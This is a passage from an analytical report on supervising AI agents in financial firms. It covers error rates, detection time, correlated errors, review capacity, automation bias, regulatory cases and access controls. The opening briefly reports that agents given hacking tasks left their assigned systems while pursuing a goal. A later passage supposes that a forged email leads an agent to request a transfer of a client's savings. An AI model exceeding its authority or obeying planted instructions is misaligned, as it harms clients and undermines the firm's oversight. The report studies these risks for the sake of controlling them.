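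The agents in these incidents had been given hacking tasks, not financial work, so the incidents are weak evidence of how often an agent that pays invoices would exceed its authority. They do show that agents can leave the system they were assigned to while pursuing a goal someone gave them.

### The missing human comparison

People make mistakes in this work too, but few of these tests compare them with AI. Deep FinResearch Bench does, grading complete investment reports on a four-point scale. Professional analysts scored 2.84 and AI scored 2.31, according to AllMind. The scores compare quality, so they do not show who made more factual errors.

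Regulatory inspections give a rough baseline for how often human auditors get their work wrong. The US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, reported that in 39% of the audits it inspected in 2024, the auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinion. The rate for all audits is probably lower, because the board picks many audits that look risky, and an unsupported opinion may still be correct. Even so, the figure shows that auditors often fall short of their profession's standards. The accounting benchmark does not cover audit, so there is no agent score to compare with this figure.

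The benchmarks for bookkeeping, bank customer service and questions on company filings give no human error rate. The accountants' reference answers score 100% because the accountants wrote the marking criteria to fit them. Reviewers of the bank test worked through each task by hand to confirm that it could be done, but this doesn't show how often a busy call-centre employee would get it wrong. The three experts who marked the accounting answers all gave the same verdict on only 89% of the criteria.

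An agent that fails 40% of the bank tasks may therefore be much worse or only somewhat worse than the staff it would replace. A bank could find out by giving the same tasks to ordinary employees under normal time pressure. A wealth manager could run the agent several times on each of two hundred old files that supervisors have already reviewed, then compare its errors with the advisers'.

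## How does speed turn a small error into a large loss?

A fast system can repeat an error many times before anyone notices. For a given type of work, adding this delay to the simple formula for expected loss gives roughly

expected loss = actions per day × error rate × loss per error × days to detection

Time to detection is the time between the first occurrence of an error and someone noticing and stopping it. Suppose a wealth manager's advisers make 40 recommendations a day, get 2% of them wrong and take five days to discover a mistake. By then, they have made four wrong recommendations. If agents make 4,000 recommendations a day and get 0.5% wrong, they make 100 wrong recommendations in the same time. The agents' error rate is a quarter of the advisers', but the firm has 25 times as many errors to correct. To get back to four, it would have to cut time to detection to 0.2 days, or 84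 minutes of a seven-hour working day.

This calculation gives each error a fixed cost, but many errors cost more the longer they last. A client who holds too few shares falls a little further behind each week that the market rises. If a fault creates errors at a steady rate and each one costs the same amount per day, the earliest errors run for the whole period and the latest for almost none of it. The total is then

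loss = errors per day × daily cost per error × (days to detection)² ÷ 2

If an agent makes 20 errors a day at a steady rate, and each costs £10 a day until it is detected, the loss is £2,500 when detection takes five days and £625 when it takes two and a half. Halving the time to detection therefore reduces the loss by three quarters.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) adapts the formula banks use for loans, which multiplies the chance that a borrower defaults by the share of the loan the bank would lose and the amount outstanding. For an agent, Nagaraj and Lee multiply the chance of a harmful action by its severity and its "blast radius", or how far the harm can reach. Detection reduces severity, because a firm can repair some of the harm it finds. They warn that the three factors can rise together, in which case multiplying their separate averages would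 understate the loss. For example, a fraudster who tricks a payments agent would aim for the largest account the agent can reach. Nagaraj and Lee work at the US Federal Reserve but write in a personal capacity, and their numbers are illustrative.

### Why a shared cause makes the worst day worse

A firm that averages 100 errors a day may make about 100 every day, or it may usually make fewer and occasionally make thousands. Which pattern it follows depends on whether the errors are correlated, meaning that they tend to occur together because the decisions share a model, data source or instruction.

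Suppose an agent makes *N* decisions, each with a probability *p* of being wrong. Count a wrong decision as 1 and a right one as 0. The variance of one decision is then *p*(1−*p*), and if the errors are independent, the variance of the total is *N* times that. If any two decisions have a correlation *r*, each of the *N*(*N*−1) ordered pairs adds a further *rp*(1−*p*), which gives

variance of the error count = *Np*(1−*p*)[1 + (*N*−1)*r*]

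An agent that makes 10,000 decisions a day with a 1% error rate makes an average of 100 errors a day, whatever the correlation between errors (*r*). The standard deviation is about 10 if the errors are independent and about 223 if *r* is 0.05. Since the count cannot fall below zero, a spread that wide means many ordinary days and a few with far more errors. For example, the agent might make about 78 errors on 99 days out of 100 and about 2,300 on the remaining day. A supervisor who watched it for a month would probably see only the ordinary days and estimate the average at about 78 errors a day instead of 100.

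Larger volume does little to reduce this variation when errors are correlated. The standard deviation falls from 10% of the mean at 10,000 decisions to 1% at a million if errors are independent, but stays at about 2.2 times the mean if *r* is 0.05. Nagaraj and Lee derive a similar result for a group of agents that share a model, in which the shared model sets a minimum for the group's worst-case losses, however many agents join.

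The research closest to this question measures other kinds of correlation. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) tested whether models tend to get questions wrong together when the questions require the same missing knowledge. Within one model, independently drawn answers showed no detectable pattern. A pattern appeared when all the questions in a run shared a random seed, which fixes the model's random choices, or the same worked examples in the prompt. This is partly reassuring for a firm that starts a fresh run for each client. But the firm would probably give every run the same standing instructions, and its client files resemble one another more than benchmark questions do, so its errors could be more correlated.

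Using several models may help less than a firm expects. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if each had picked a wrong answer at random. More accurate models agreed more often, even when they came from different companies. The 60% figure measures how often two models make the same mistake once both are wrong, while *r* measures how often decisions go wrong together, so 60% is not a value for *r*.

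*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. These figures probably exaggerate how far the models share flaws, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any mistaken belief.

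A firm could estimate *r* from its own records by comparing the actual variation in its daily error count with the variation expected by chance. If the standard deviation in the example above were 30 instead of 10, *r* would be about 0.0008, so a correlation far too small to notice between any two files would triple the spread. The estimate would be too low if the records contained no very bad day. The firm could also change one instruction or data feed in a test and count how many decisions changed.

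### How an error spreads

An error can spread within a single task. If an agent completes each step correctly 99% of the time and nothing corrects its slips, the chance that it gets through 50 steps without one is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 60%

To complete 99% of such tasks, the agent would need to get about 99.98% of steps right. This calculation assumes that steps fail independently and that any error ruins the result. If the agent caught and corrected half of its errors, it would complete about 78% of the tasks.

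For the client who retires next year, the agent might misread her retirement date in the second step and then calculate her income needs, choose funds and write the rationale without another mistake. A reviewer who checked only the later steps would find nothing wrong. IBM Promontory's *Beyond the Black Box*, a consultancy's paper on managing the risks of agents, describes this as small reasoning errors compounding into larger failures but gives no measurements of how often it happens.

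An error saved in a client's record can affect later tasks. Suppose the agent copies the wrong date from the phone note into the client's record. A month later, a tax agent uses the record to plan her pension withdrawals, and another agent sends her a letter about them. Neither reads the original note, because the record looks like an established fact. Reversing the share sale would leave the wrong date in place, so the firm would also have to find every later action that relied on it. Tracing those actions is easier if the record shows who or what entered the date and from which source.

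An error can also reach many clients at once through a shared instruction. Suppose a wealth manager tells its agent to assume retirement at 65 whenever a file is unclear, and 900 files are unclear. A team of 30 advisers would probably apply the rule unevenly, and one of them might ask whether it suits a client who has already retired. One agent may apply it the same way to all 900 files in a morning. A change to the underlying model can also affect many clients at once. IBM Promontory warns that a supplier may update a model without notice and so alter how a firm's agent reasons.

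Finally, one agent may pass an error to another that treats it as reliable. If each wrong output leads other agents to produce an average of β further wrong outputs, one original error eventually becomes

total errors = 1 ÷ (1 − β)

as long as β is below 1. At 0.5 the total is two, and at 0.9 it is ten. At 1 or above, the average chain has no natural end, and errors keep spreading until the firm stops the agents or they run out of work. IBM Promontory considers agents that coordinate others especially risky, because one wrong instruction from them can affect many later actions.

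Firms can lower β by limiting which agents read each other's work. Nagaraj and Lee argue that separating the technical connections may not be enough, because one agent can also persuade another in ordinary language. In their model, agents that defer to one another more under stress start to fail together, even if they run on different AI models. They don't estimate how strong these effects are in real firms. The same process could spread between institutions, which is a question for financial stability.

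### Three errors in older software

Three cases settled by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) show how these factors combine. The firms used conventional software, and all three settled without admitting or denying the findings. The facts come from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), *In the Matter of AXA Rosenberg Group LLC* (2011) and *In the Matter of Betterment LLC* (2023).

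| Firm | Fault | How long it lasted | Reach | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, a broker | Old code sent the same orders repeatedly | About 45 minutes | 154 stocks | More than $460 million |
| AXA Rosenberg, an investment manager | Two parts of a model used different units | 29 to 31 months | 608 client portfolios | $216.8 million |
| Betterment, an automated adviser (coding errors only) | Two errors switched off a tax service | 31 and 33 months | About 760 accounts | $1.1 million in potential tax benefits |

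Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its programs split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The program still contained code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That code used to count the shares already bought or sold and stop when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting function elsewhere without retesting the old code.

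In July 2012 Knight installed new code on the eight servers that ran the program, but a technician missed one of them and nobody checked the work. The new code reused a switch that had activated the old code. When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth ran the old code, whose check for completed orders no longer worked, so it kept sending more. From 212 customer orders, Knight made more than 4 million trades and ended up with billions of dollars of shares it did not want. Knight lost an average of about $10 million for each minute the fault lasted.

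Starting at about 8 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that identified the fault. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but the program sending the new orders never received that information.

Knight had also set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but had not connected it to anything that could stop trading. At the morning's average pace, the account would have passed $2 million in less than a second. The screen showed staff the growing positions but not the limits, which they had to know from memory. Staff then removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which activated the old code there as well. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013)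 called its first enforcement action under a rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their access to markets.

AXA Rosenberg chose investments with a computer model. One part of the model estimated risks, and another, the optimiser, balanced those risks against expected returns. In April 2007 two programmers connected a new risk component to the optimiser. Some of the risk figures arrived as decimals and others as percentages, and the optimiser did not convert them to the same scale, so it gave too little weight to risks that many shares have in common, such as a downturn in one industry. The firm's simulations did not reveal the mistake before it began using the new version, and nothing visibly ran out of control afterwards.

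Clients complained that their portfolios were too exposed to particular industries and performed poorly. An employee found the error in June 2009 while testing the next version of the model and proposed fixing it immediately. The co-founder, Barr Rosenberg, told staff to keep quiet about the error and delay fixing it, according to the SEC (2011). The SEC charged him separately with fraud. The firm corrected US portfolios that September and the others by early November. In the meantime it told one client that market volatility explained the poor results, and it did not tell clients about the error until April 2010.

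The 608 portfolios lost an average of about $357,000 each. The model ran for 26 months before anyone identified the error, so the delay and the number of portfolios mattered far more than the speed of any trade. The concealment also shows a limit of technical detection, because the delay after the employee found the fault was a management decision.

Betterment offered clients an automated service that sold funds at a loss and replaced them with similar ones, so that clients could use the losses to reduce their taxes. One coding error stopped two databases from exchanging information, which turned the service off for at least 150 accounts that had asked for it. Another turned it off for more than 600 accounts held by joint trusts. The errors prevented trades, so there were no strange trades for a supervisor to notice. Betterment learned of one error from an outside adviser's question and of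 the other from a client's.

The totals for the whole case are larger. Over 25,000 accounts lost about $4 million in potential tax benefits, but most of that did not come from coding errors. Clients lost about $1.9 million because Betterment had begun checking accounts every other day while still telling them it checked daily. Another $1 million came from restrictions built into the service that Betterment had not disclosed to clients who combined certain portfolios. The $9 million penalty also covered failures to keep records and to notify clients of changes to their contracts, so it does not measure what the software errors cost.

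### What changes when the software is an agent

Volume and time to detection matter as much with AI agents as they did in these cases. A firm whose agent places wrong orders needs a limit that stops them, just as Knight needed one, and an agent's failure to act is as hard to notice as the missing actions were at Betterment. The way firms found the affected clients in these cases may work less well with agents.

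Conventional software usually makes the same mistake whenever the same conditions occur, so Betterment could search for every joint trust account once it understood the second error. But an agent that reads free text may respond differently to two notes that mean the same thing. It might correctly handle "she retires next June" but treat "she is thinking of stopping work next summer" as too vague to act on. The affected clients would have nothing in common except how an employee phrased a note, so no database field would identify them.

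Rerunning the file may not reproduce the error, since the agent can answer differently the second time. This slows an investigation, but if mistakes depend partly on chance, they will also be scattered among clients instead of affecting everyone on the same morning. Ali's results support this for independently drawn answers, although shared instructions can still cause errors to affect many clients at once.

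IBM Promontory also expects failures by agents to look like plausible actions instead of system outages, which makes them harder to detect. For example, an agent working from the wrong retirement date can sell too many of a client's shares and write a sensible explanation based on that date. AXA Rosenberg is probably a better guide than Knight to how an advisory agent would fail, because each AXA Rosenberg portfolio could look reasonable by itself, while Knight's number of trades was obviously abnormal once somebody looked. The comparison is imperfect because a reviewer can check an agent's written rationale, and AXA Rosenberg's clients had no such rationale to check.

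### When automation lowers total risk

Supporters of automation can reply that software makes fewer mistakes, that it can detect them faster, and that a firm can correct every case at once. All three would reduce losses. Whether they outweigh the larger volume depends on how each factor changes. Total expected loss falls if

volume ratio × error-rate ratio × loss-per-error ratio × detection-time ratio < 1

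where each ratio divides the figure for agents by the figure for people. In the wealth manager's case, 100 times the volume and a quarter of the error rate give 25, so the other two ratios must multiply to less than 1/25. The firm would break even if it detected errors in one day instead of five and limited orders so that an average error cost a fifth as much. If it kept the volume at 40 recommendations a day, the lower error rate alone would cut the number of errors from four to one.

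A client may be better off even if the firm's total loss rises. Her chance of receiving a wrong recommendation falls from one in 50 to one in 200, and she may get a review that no adviser would have had time to do. The firm still has to find and pay for all the errors. Whether agents are good for clients therefore depends on how the harm per client compares with the benefit of the extra advice, while the amount the firm needs for compensation depends on the total loss.

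This example assumes the lower error rate, since few tests include a human comparison. Faster detection is plausible because software can check every order against a rule as it happens. Knight's case shows that information about a fault is useful only if it reaches someone who understands it or a control that can stop the work. Betterment's whole service was automated, yet its errors lasted more than two and a half years. Firms therefore have to build fast detection into automated work and look for missing actions as well as wrong ones.

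Applying one correction everywhere has had mixed results. AXA Rosenberg could repair the model for many portfolios by changing the code once, whereas a team of managers would have had to change their habits one by one. Knight also made a uniform change, but it spread the fault to seven more servers. Betterment repaired its coding errors soon after learning of them but compensated only some of the clients, partly because it wrongly concluded that the trust account error had done no harm. With an agent, an instruction that fixes one client's case may also change decisions that were correct, so the firm needs to rerun old files with the new instruction before applying it to everyone.

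Correlation between errors can leave a firm worse off even when the average loss is unchanged. In the original example, people make 200 recommendations before detection and agents with 0.2-day detection make 800, and both average four errors. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation is about 2 in both cases. If *r* is 0.05, the standard deviation rises to about 6.6 for the people and 12.8 for the agents. People's errors can also share a cause, such as the same bad training, but their advice may be less correlated than a single agent's. A firm that can absorb four errors may not be able to absorb forty, so it needs to consider the worst plausible day as well as the average.

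Faster detection also helps little if the firm cannot undo the action. Nagaraj and Lee show mathematically that detection cannot reduce the risk of irreversible harm when review cannot intercept the action, and conclude that only prevention works. A firm can sometimes make interception possible, for example by holding large payments for an hour so that a reviewer can stop a wrong one. Where no such delay is possible, the firm can deny the agent access to that type of action.

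For reversible work, a firm can limit how many clients a new instruction reaches before anyone checks the results. Knight installed its new code in stages over several days, but the trading programme that would use it did not start until 1 August, so the staged installation could not test how the code handled the programme's orders. A wealth manager would learn more by letting its agent apply a new instruction to 40 real files and having advisers review them before it continued. If the instruction made every decision wrong, the firm would have to correct the decisions for 40 clients instead of 4,000.

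## Can people still supervise work done at this pace?

People can properly check only a small share of a fast agent's work unless the firm employs a very large number of reviewers. The amount of work reviewers can check in a given time grows roughly in line with their number, whereas an agent's output can grow a hundredfold with no new staff.

### How many reviewers full checking takes

Suppose the wealth manager's agents make 4,000 recommendations a day and a reviewer needs six minutes for each. Checking them all takes

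4,000 × 6 minutes = 24,000 minutes = 400 hours

If a firm's AI agents made 4,000 recommendations a day and each received a six-minute review, the firm would need 50 reviewers working eight hours without a break. Six minutes is enough to read a short rationale and compare it with the client's file, but not to redo the analysis. At twenty minutes each, the firm would need 167 reviewers. If ten reviewers had to check everything, they would have 72 seconds for each recommendation.

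Even 50 reviewers would fall behind. They can clear 500 items an hour, which is exactly the rate at which 4,000 items arrive over eight hours, so they would have no spare time to work off a backlog after a slow hour. The simplest queue model has one reviewer, with random arrivals and random variation in how long each review takes. The average time from an item's arrival to its completion is then

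time in hours = 1 ÷ (items the reviewer can clear per hour − items arriving per hour)

For a reviewer who clears 10 items an hour, the average delay is half an hour when 8 arrive per hour, two hours when 9.5 arrive, and ten hours when 9.9 arrive. At 10, the queue has no stable length. A manager who sees that this reviewer is busy 80% of the time and adds less than a fifth more work might therefore quadruple the delay. A team that shares one queue has shorter delays than a lone reviewer who is equally busy, because somebody is likely to be free soon, but it also needs some spare capacity.

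Agents also tend to work in bursts. After a change of instruction, an agent might process 900 files in a morning, which would take one reviewer more than eleven days to check. Clients have to wait for that review if a human in the loop must approve each action, whereas a human on the loop may review the files only after the actions have taken effect. In that case, losses from any fault grow until somebody notices it.

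### What a sample can find

The firm could check a sample instead. One reviewer can check 80 recommendations a day, or 2% of the total. With an error rate of 0.5%, the agents make about 20 errors a day, and the chance that the sample includes at least one is

1 − 0.995⁸⁰ ≈ 33%

Reviewers also overlook some errors. If they notice 70% of the errors they see, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.7 × 0.005)⁸⁰ ≈ 25%

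At that rate, reviewers take about four days on average to find a first error, and by then the agents have made about 80. The table gives the same calculation for larger samples.

| Items checked per day | Reviewers needed | Chance of catching at least one error | Average number caught, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1 | 25% | 0.3 |
| 400 | 5 | 75% | 1.4 |
| 850 | 11 | 95% | 3 |
| 4,000 | 50 | Almost 100% | 14 |

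Checking a sample is much better at revealing a widespread fault than a rare one. If a bad instruction made 10% of the recommendations wrong, 80 checks would have a 99.7% chance of catching at least one of them, assuming that reviewers have an independent 70% chance of noticing each wrong recommendation they check. In practice, a rationale that misleads one reviewer would probably mislead the next, so the true figure would be lower. Catching one error helps other clients only if the reviewer looks for the cause and searches for similar cases.

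Sampling can help a firm decide when to stop checking a type of work. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, recommends about 3/*q* clean checks first, where *q* is the error rate below which the firm would accept skipping review. If the true error rate were *q*, the chance of that many clean checks in a row would be only about 5%. For a *q* of 0.5%, the firm needs 600 clean checks, or 60 hours of a reviewer's time. If reviewers notice only 70% of errors, it needs about 860. The rule covers one kind of task at a time, so 600 clean pension files are no evidence about mortgages, and a new version of the model would be a good reason to start the count again.

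### How well reviewers notice errors

The 70% detection rate used in these calculations may be too high. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a trial in which 522 reviewers of academic papers found an average of 2.6 of nine major errors, and short training helped only modestly. At that detection rate of 29%, the daily sample's chance of catching an error would fall from 25% to 11%. The wealth manager's reviewers may do better, because a portfolio recommendation is probably easier to check than a research paper.

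Reviewers may also check less carefully when the work comes from a machine. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI risks, describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data using suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort or if they had a favourable view of AI. The task was far simpler than checking investment advice, but an adviser also has to do more work to reject an agent's proposal than to accept it.

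A heavy workload probably makes over-reliance worse. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 synthesis by Parasuraman and Manzey, who attributed over-reliance on automated aids in aviation, medicine and the military to how people allocate limited attention. A reviewer with a long queue has good reason to spend less time checking the source that is usually right.

Professionals seem less prone to automation bias than the participants in many experiments. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the answer and earned more by finishing quickly. The seven studies that gave experts realistic tasks from their own field found either much weaker evidence of bias or none. Incentives may therefore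 matter as much as psychology. A firm that judges reviewers by how many files they clear gives them the same incentive to rush that the online workers had.

*Counting the Bandages* separates the effect of trust from that of skill in an experiment where reviewers checked briefs from a drafter that made errors 30% of the time. The reviewers were AI models, so the results are only suggestive about people. When told the true error rate, they looked something up in every review, and no wrong figure reached the client. When told the rate was 3%, they looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Whenever they looked up a line that exposed the error, they corrected it. If people behave similarly, a firm should record whether a reviewer opened the note of the client's phone call, because the approval time alone shows little.

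Even a careful reader cannot detect some errors from the document alone. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on legal AI, points out that a lawyer can look up an invented citation, but a missing precedent leaves no trace in the document and can be found only by redoing the research. Similarly, a proposal to sell some of a client's shares may be sensible given everything it mentions and still overlook a second pension recorded elsewhere in her file. A six-minute review of the proposal would not reveal the omission.

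One remedy is to have reviewers form their own view before they see the AI's answer. This reduces over-reliance, according to earlier research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), but it takes nearly as long as doing the work without an agent. Using explanations from the AI takes less time. They reduce over-reliance when they make checking the answer easier than solving the task alone, but can otherwise increase it. An agent that links the retirement date to the sentence in the phone note therefore helps a reviewer more than one that writes three paragraphs about its reasoning.

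Mandatory checks also have drawbacks. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026), which proposes a procedure for accountants but does not test it, warns that such checks can use up scarce time, become a formality, or strengthen a person's attachment to a mistaken first opinion.

### Citigroup's 711 warnings

A trading mistake at Citigroup in May 2022, described in the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), shows that an approval can be a weak safeguard. The PRA, or Prudential Regulation Authority, is the part of the Bank of England that oversees the soundness of banks and large investment firms.

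A trader in London meant to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million but typed 58 million into the units field instead of the value field. The system created $444 billion of orders in 349 stocks. The trader checked only one field, which should have shown the basket's value. Because a price feed was down, the system multiplied the quantity by −1 and showed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

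A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 visible unless the trader scrolled down. Sixty-five were hard blocks, which a trader could not override. The trader overrode the rest with one click, without reading the whole list. A second pop-up showed that the remaining orders were worth about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". Both approvals took less than a minute.

The hard blocks had already removed $248 billion of orders, and later controls stopped or suspended most of the rest. Citigroup still sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order about 14 minutes after placing it. An index of European shares fell just over 4% within the first five minutes. Citigroup lost $48 million, and the regulators fined it £27.8 million and £33.9 million.

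Two other teams could have stopped the trade sooner. The team that normally monitored such orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not act on 284 alerts, each about an order worth more than $25 million. Staff there were telephoning trading desks and reading the news to find out why the market was falling. The second team's system filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. The trader noticed an unexpected position on a separate risk screen and cancelled the order. The second team's email to the covering desk came 20 minutes later.

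The FCA concluded that a hard limit on the total value of a basket would have prevented the incident. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, but the London desk had none.

No AI agent was involved, and the person who made the mistake also approved the order. An independent reviewer might have noticed the total. But the approval failed for reasons that would apply equally to agents' work. If a firm shows advisers a long list of proposals with one button to accept them all, some will press it without reading the list. A cap on order size easily stops a $444 billion order, but it is a weaker remedy for agents' mistakes, because an agent that sells slightly too many of a client's shares stays below any sensible cap.

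### When a software company doubled its output

Programmers have already gone through a version of this change. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests merged per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change, which a colleague traditionally reviews before the company merges it into the product.

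Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Total volume grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The company coped mainly by changing how it reviewed code.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Received a written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
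| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. The amount each person reviewed carefully therefore hardly changed as the volume of work grew. These shares, applied to the growth in volume, suggest that the number of changes no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

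The merge rate fell slightly, though He et al. describe it as essentially flat, and the share of changes that reversed earlier ones did not rise. They treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that the merge rate means little once reviewers have become more lenient, and that neither measure captures hidden defects, outages or code that will be hard to maintain.

The study suggests that a financial firm's usual statistics could miss the same change. A bank with a 98% approval rate could not tell whether supervisors were reading the files unless it also logged review times and rejections.

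The study does not show that a bank could also review less without harm. Programmers can test a change automatically before release and reverse it afterwards, and many faults show up within days. But investment errors can stay hidden for years, as at AXA Rosenberg, and reversing a mistaken share sale can be expensive. The study also does not show that banks would let human review decline, since the law requires them to supervise and they could slow their agents down instead. It covers only one company, which was enthusiastic about AI and did not limit spending on the tools.

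### Where future reviewers would learn to judge

Supervisors usually learn to recognise a bad file by preparing many files as juniors. If agents take over the preparation, a firm may run short of people who can check it, but only after a long delay. Suppose a firm has 50 reviewers who each stay for ten years, so it promotes five juniors a year, and each junior needs six years of practice before promotion. If the firm stopped hiring juniors today, those it already employs would fill the vacancies for six years. If it then started hiring again, the new recruits would need another six years of practice, during which 30 of the 50 reviewers would leave without being replaced.

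The evidence that AI weakens people's ability to review work is indirect. *Trusting the Tool* cites research on office work in which fluent AI assistance gave people a strong sense of understanding but the least learning. He et al. cite findings that the ability to evaluate and correct AI-written code is still concentrated among experienced developers. They also say that long reliance on AI can erode such skills, but for this they cite a conceptual framework, not a measurement. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) argues that hospitals must preserve pathologists' own ability to read tissue samples because nobody can oversee a diagnostic system without it. None of these sources measures whether junior bankers or auditors who work with agents become worse reviewers.

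Juniors might learn faster by reviewing agents' work, because they would see many more cases. But they would need to find out when they were wrong, and a junior who approves a plausible mistake may never hear about it. A firm could have juniors complete a fixed share of files by hand before seeing the agent's version, then discuss the differences with a senior colleague.

It could also plant known errors in the queue each month and compare how many of them junior and senior reviewers catch. The results may overstate how well both groups perform, because planted errors can be easier to detect than natural ones, as *Counting the Bandages* notes. A widening gap between the groups would still be a useful warning.

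### What FINRA expects of brokers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that regulates US brokers, already requires each firm to have a "reasonably designed" supervisory system tailored to its business, whatever tools it uses (Rule 3110). FINRA's *Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), published in December, discusses agents for the first time, according to a summary by the law firm Debevoise, *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025).

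FINRA is concerned that agents may act without human approval, exceed their authority or reason in so many steps that nobody can trace the result. It suggests that brokers consider how to monitor agents' access to systems and data, where to involve a person, and how to track agents' decisions and restrict their actions. For generative AI in general, it mentions storing prompts and outputs, recording which version of a model the firm used and having people check outputs regularly.

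In a January 2026 post, *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, FINRA's chief regulatory operations officer, Greg Ruppert, describes six types of agent that brokers are beginning to explore, including agents that execute trades. He observes that agents lack tacit knowledge and may lack the predictability that traditional supervision relies on. For example, an experienced adviser who reads that a client is "thinking of stopping work next summer" would know to call her before selling anything. A supervisor may never have written that rule down because no adviser needed it.

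Both documents state that they create no new requirements, and neither says how many of an agent's actions a person must check. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reads FINRA's report as expecting at least some human oversight or adjusted quality-control testing, but FINRA's section on agents says only that firms "may wish to consider" such matters.

IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI* reports that Steve Randich, FINRA's chief information officer, told a conference that firms' supervisory obligations "don't change because of AI". He wants accountable people at each firm to look at the results, and expects this to matter more as agents become more autonomous. A broker that checks 80 of 4,000 actions would therefore itself have to justify that number. Records of its error rates and of how often its reviewers catch planted mistakes would make that easier.

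### Whether sorting by risk solves the problem

Firms can object that nobody needs to check everything. They could have people review every high-risk action and only a sample of the rest. Whether this works depends on how many of the errors end up in the high-risk group:

share of errors caught = share of errors in the high-risk group × share of those that reviewers notice

Suppose the wealth manager puts 400 of its 4,000 daily recommendations in that group, which five reviewers can check. If the group contains 16 of the day's 20 errors and reviewers notice 70% of them, they catch about 11, close to the 14 that 50 reviewers would catch by checking everything. But if the sorting is no better than chance, the group contains two errors and the reviewers catch one or two.

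Sorting works best when the danger depends on something the firm knows before the agent interprets anything, such as the value of a payment or whether the firm has paid the recipient before. In an earlier incident at Citigroup, in 2018, the monitoring system did not rank alerts by size, so staff dealt with them in sequence. They did not see an alert about a large rejected sell order until the market had closed, and the firm lost $2.7 million. After reviewing the incident, Citigroup decided to rank alerts by value, according to the PRA.

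Sorting cases by risk fails when an error makes a case look safe. If a client plans to retire "next year" and an agent reads this as "in five years", it will propose a portfolio suited to someone retiring in five years. The proposal will look routine, so the firm will put it in the low-risk group. A rule that compares the agent's date with the client's original record might detect the conflict, but not if the correct date appears only in the phone note that the agent misread.

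Reviewers can also no longer rely on the quality of the writing to choose which files to read closely. *Ignore the Writing* (Kostakos, 2026) argues that academic reviewers long treated clear, thorough prose as a sign of careful work, and that AI has made that sign unreliable by making good prose available to everyone. A supervisor at a wealth manager might likewise have taken a second look at an adviser's thin or confused rationale, but an agent can write as fluent a rationale for a mistake as for a sound decision.

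Low-risk cases can also be dangerous together. An agent might assume retirement at 65 in 900 unclear files, each involving a modest sum and an ordinary trade. No single file belongs in the high-risk group, but the instruction they share does, at least until people have checked its first results.

Checking a random sample of the remaining low-risk work can show how much the sorting misses. The 3/*q* rule requires 600 checks for an error rate of 0.5%, which would take one reviewer eight working days at 80 checks a day. If the reviewer found no errors and missed none, the firm could be fairly confident that the agents were making fewer than 18 errors a day across 3,600 daily low-risk recommendations. To bring that limit below two a day, the firm would need 6,000 checks with no errors. These would take the same reviewer 75 working days, and the supplier might update the model before then.

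## Can software supervise the agents instead?

Software can check every action an agent takes, however many there are. It is reliable when the check compares two numbers, such as an order's value and a limit, but much less reliable when it has to judge whether the order suits the client. A firm can therefore begin with controls that need no judgement and have people and other AI models review whatever those controls let through.

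Developers call the controls they build around a model its *harness*. Regulation Tomorrow (2026) reports that in September 2026 the FCA used "harness engineering" to mean the environment, controls and processes that make a model's outputs useful, safe and reliable. Two wealth managers can buy the same model and face very different risks if one lets it send orders straight to the market and the other puts orders through several checks first.

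### Limiting what an agent can reach

An agent works through user accounts, as an employee does, and the firm decides what each account can do. Under the principle of *least privilege*, the firm grants only the access the task needs. A portfolio agent could read a client's file and place orders in approved funds, but it could not change her bank details or withdraw cash. If a forged email led the agent to request a transfer of her savings to a new bank account, the payment system would refuse it.

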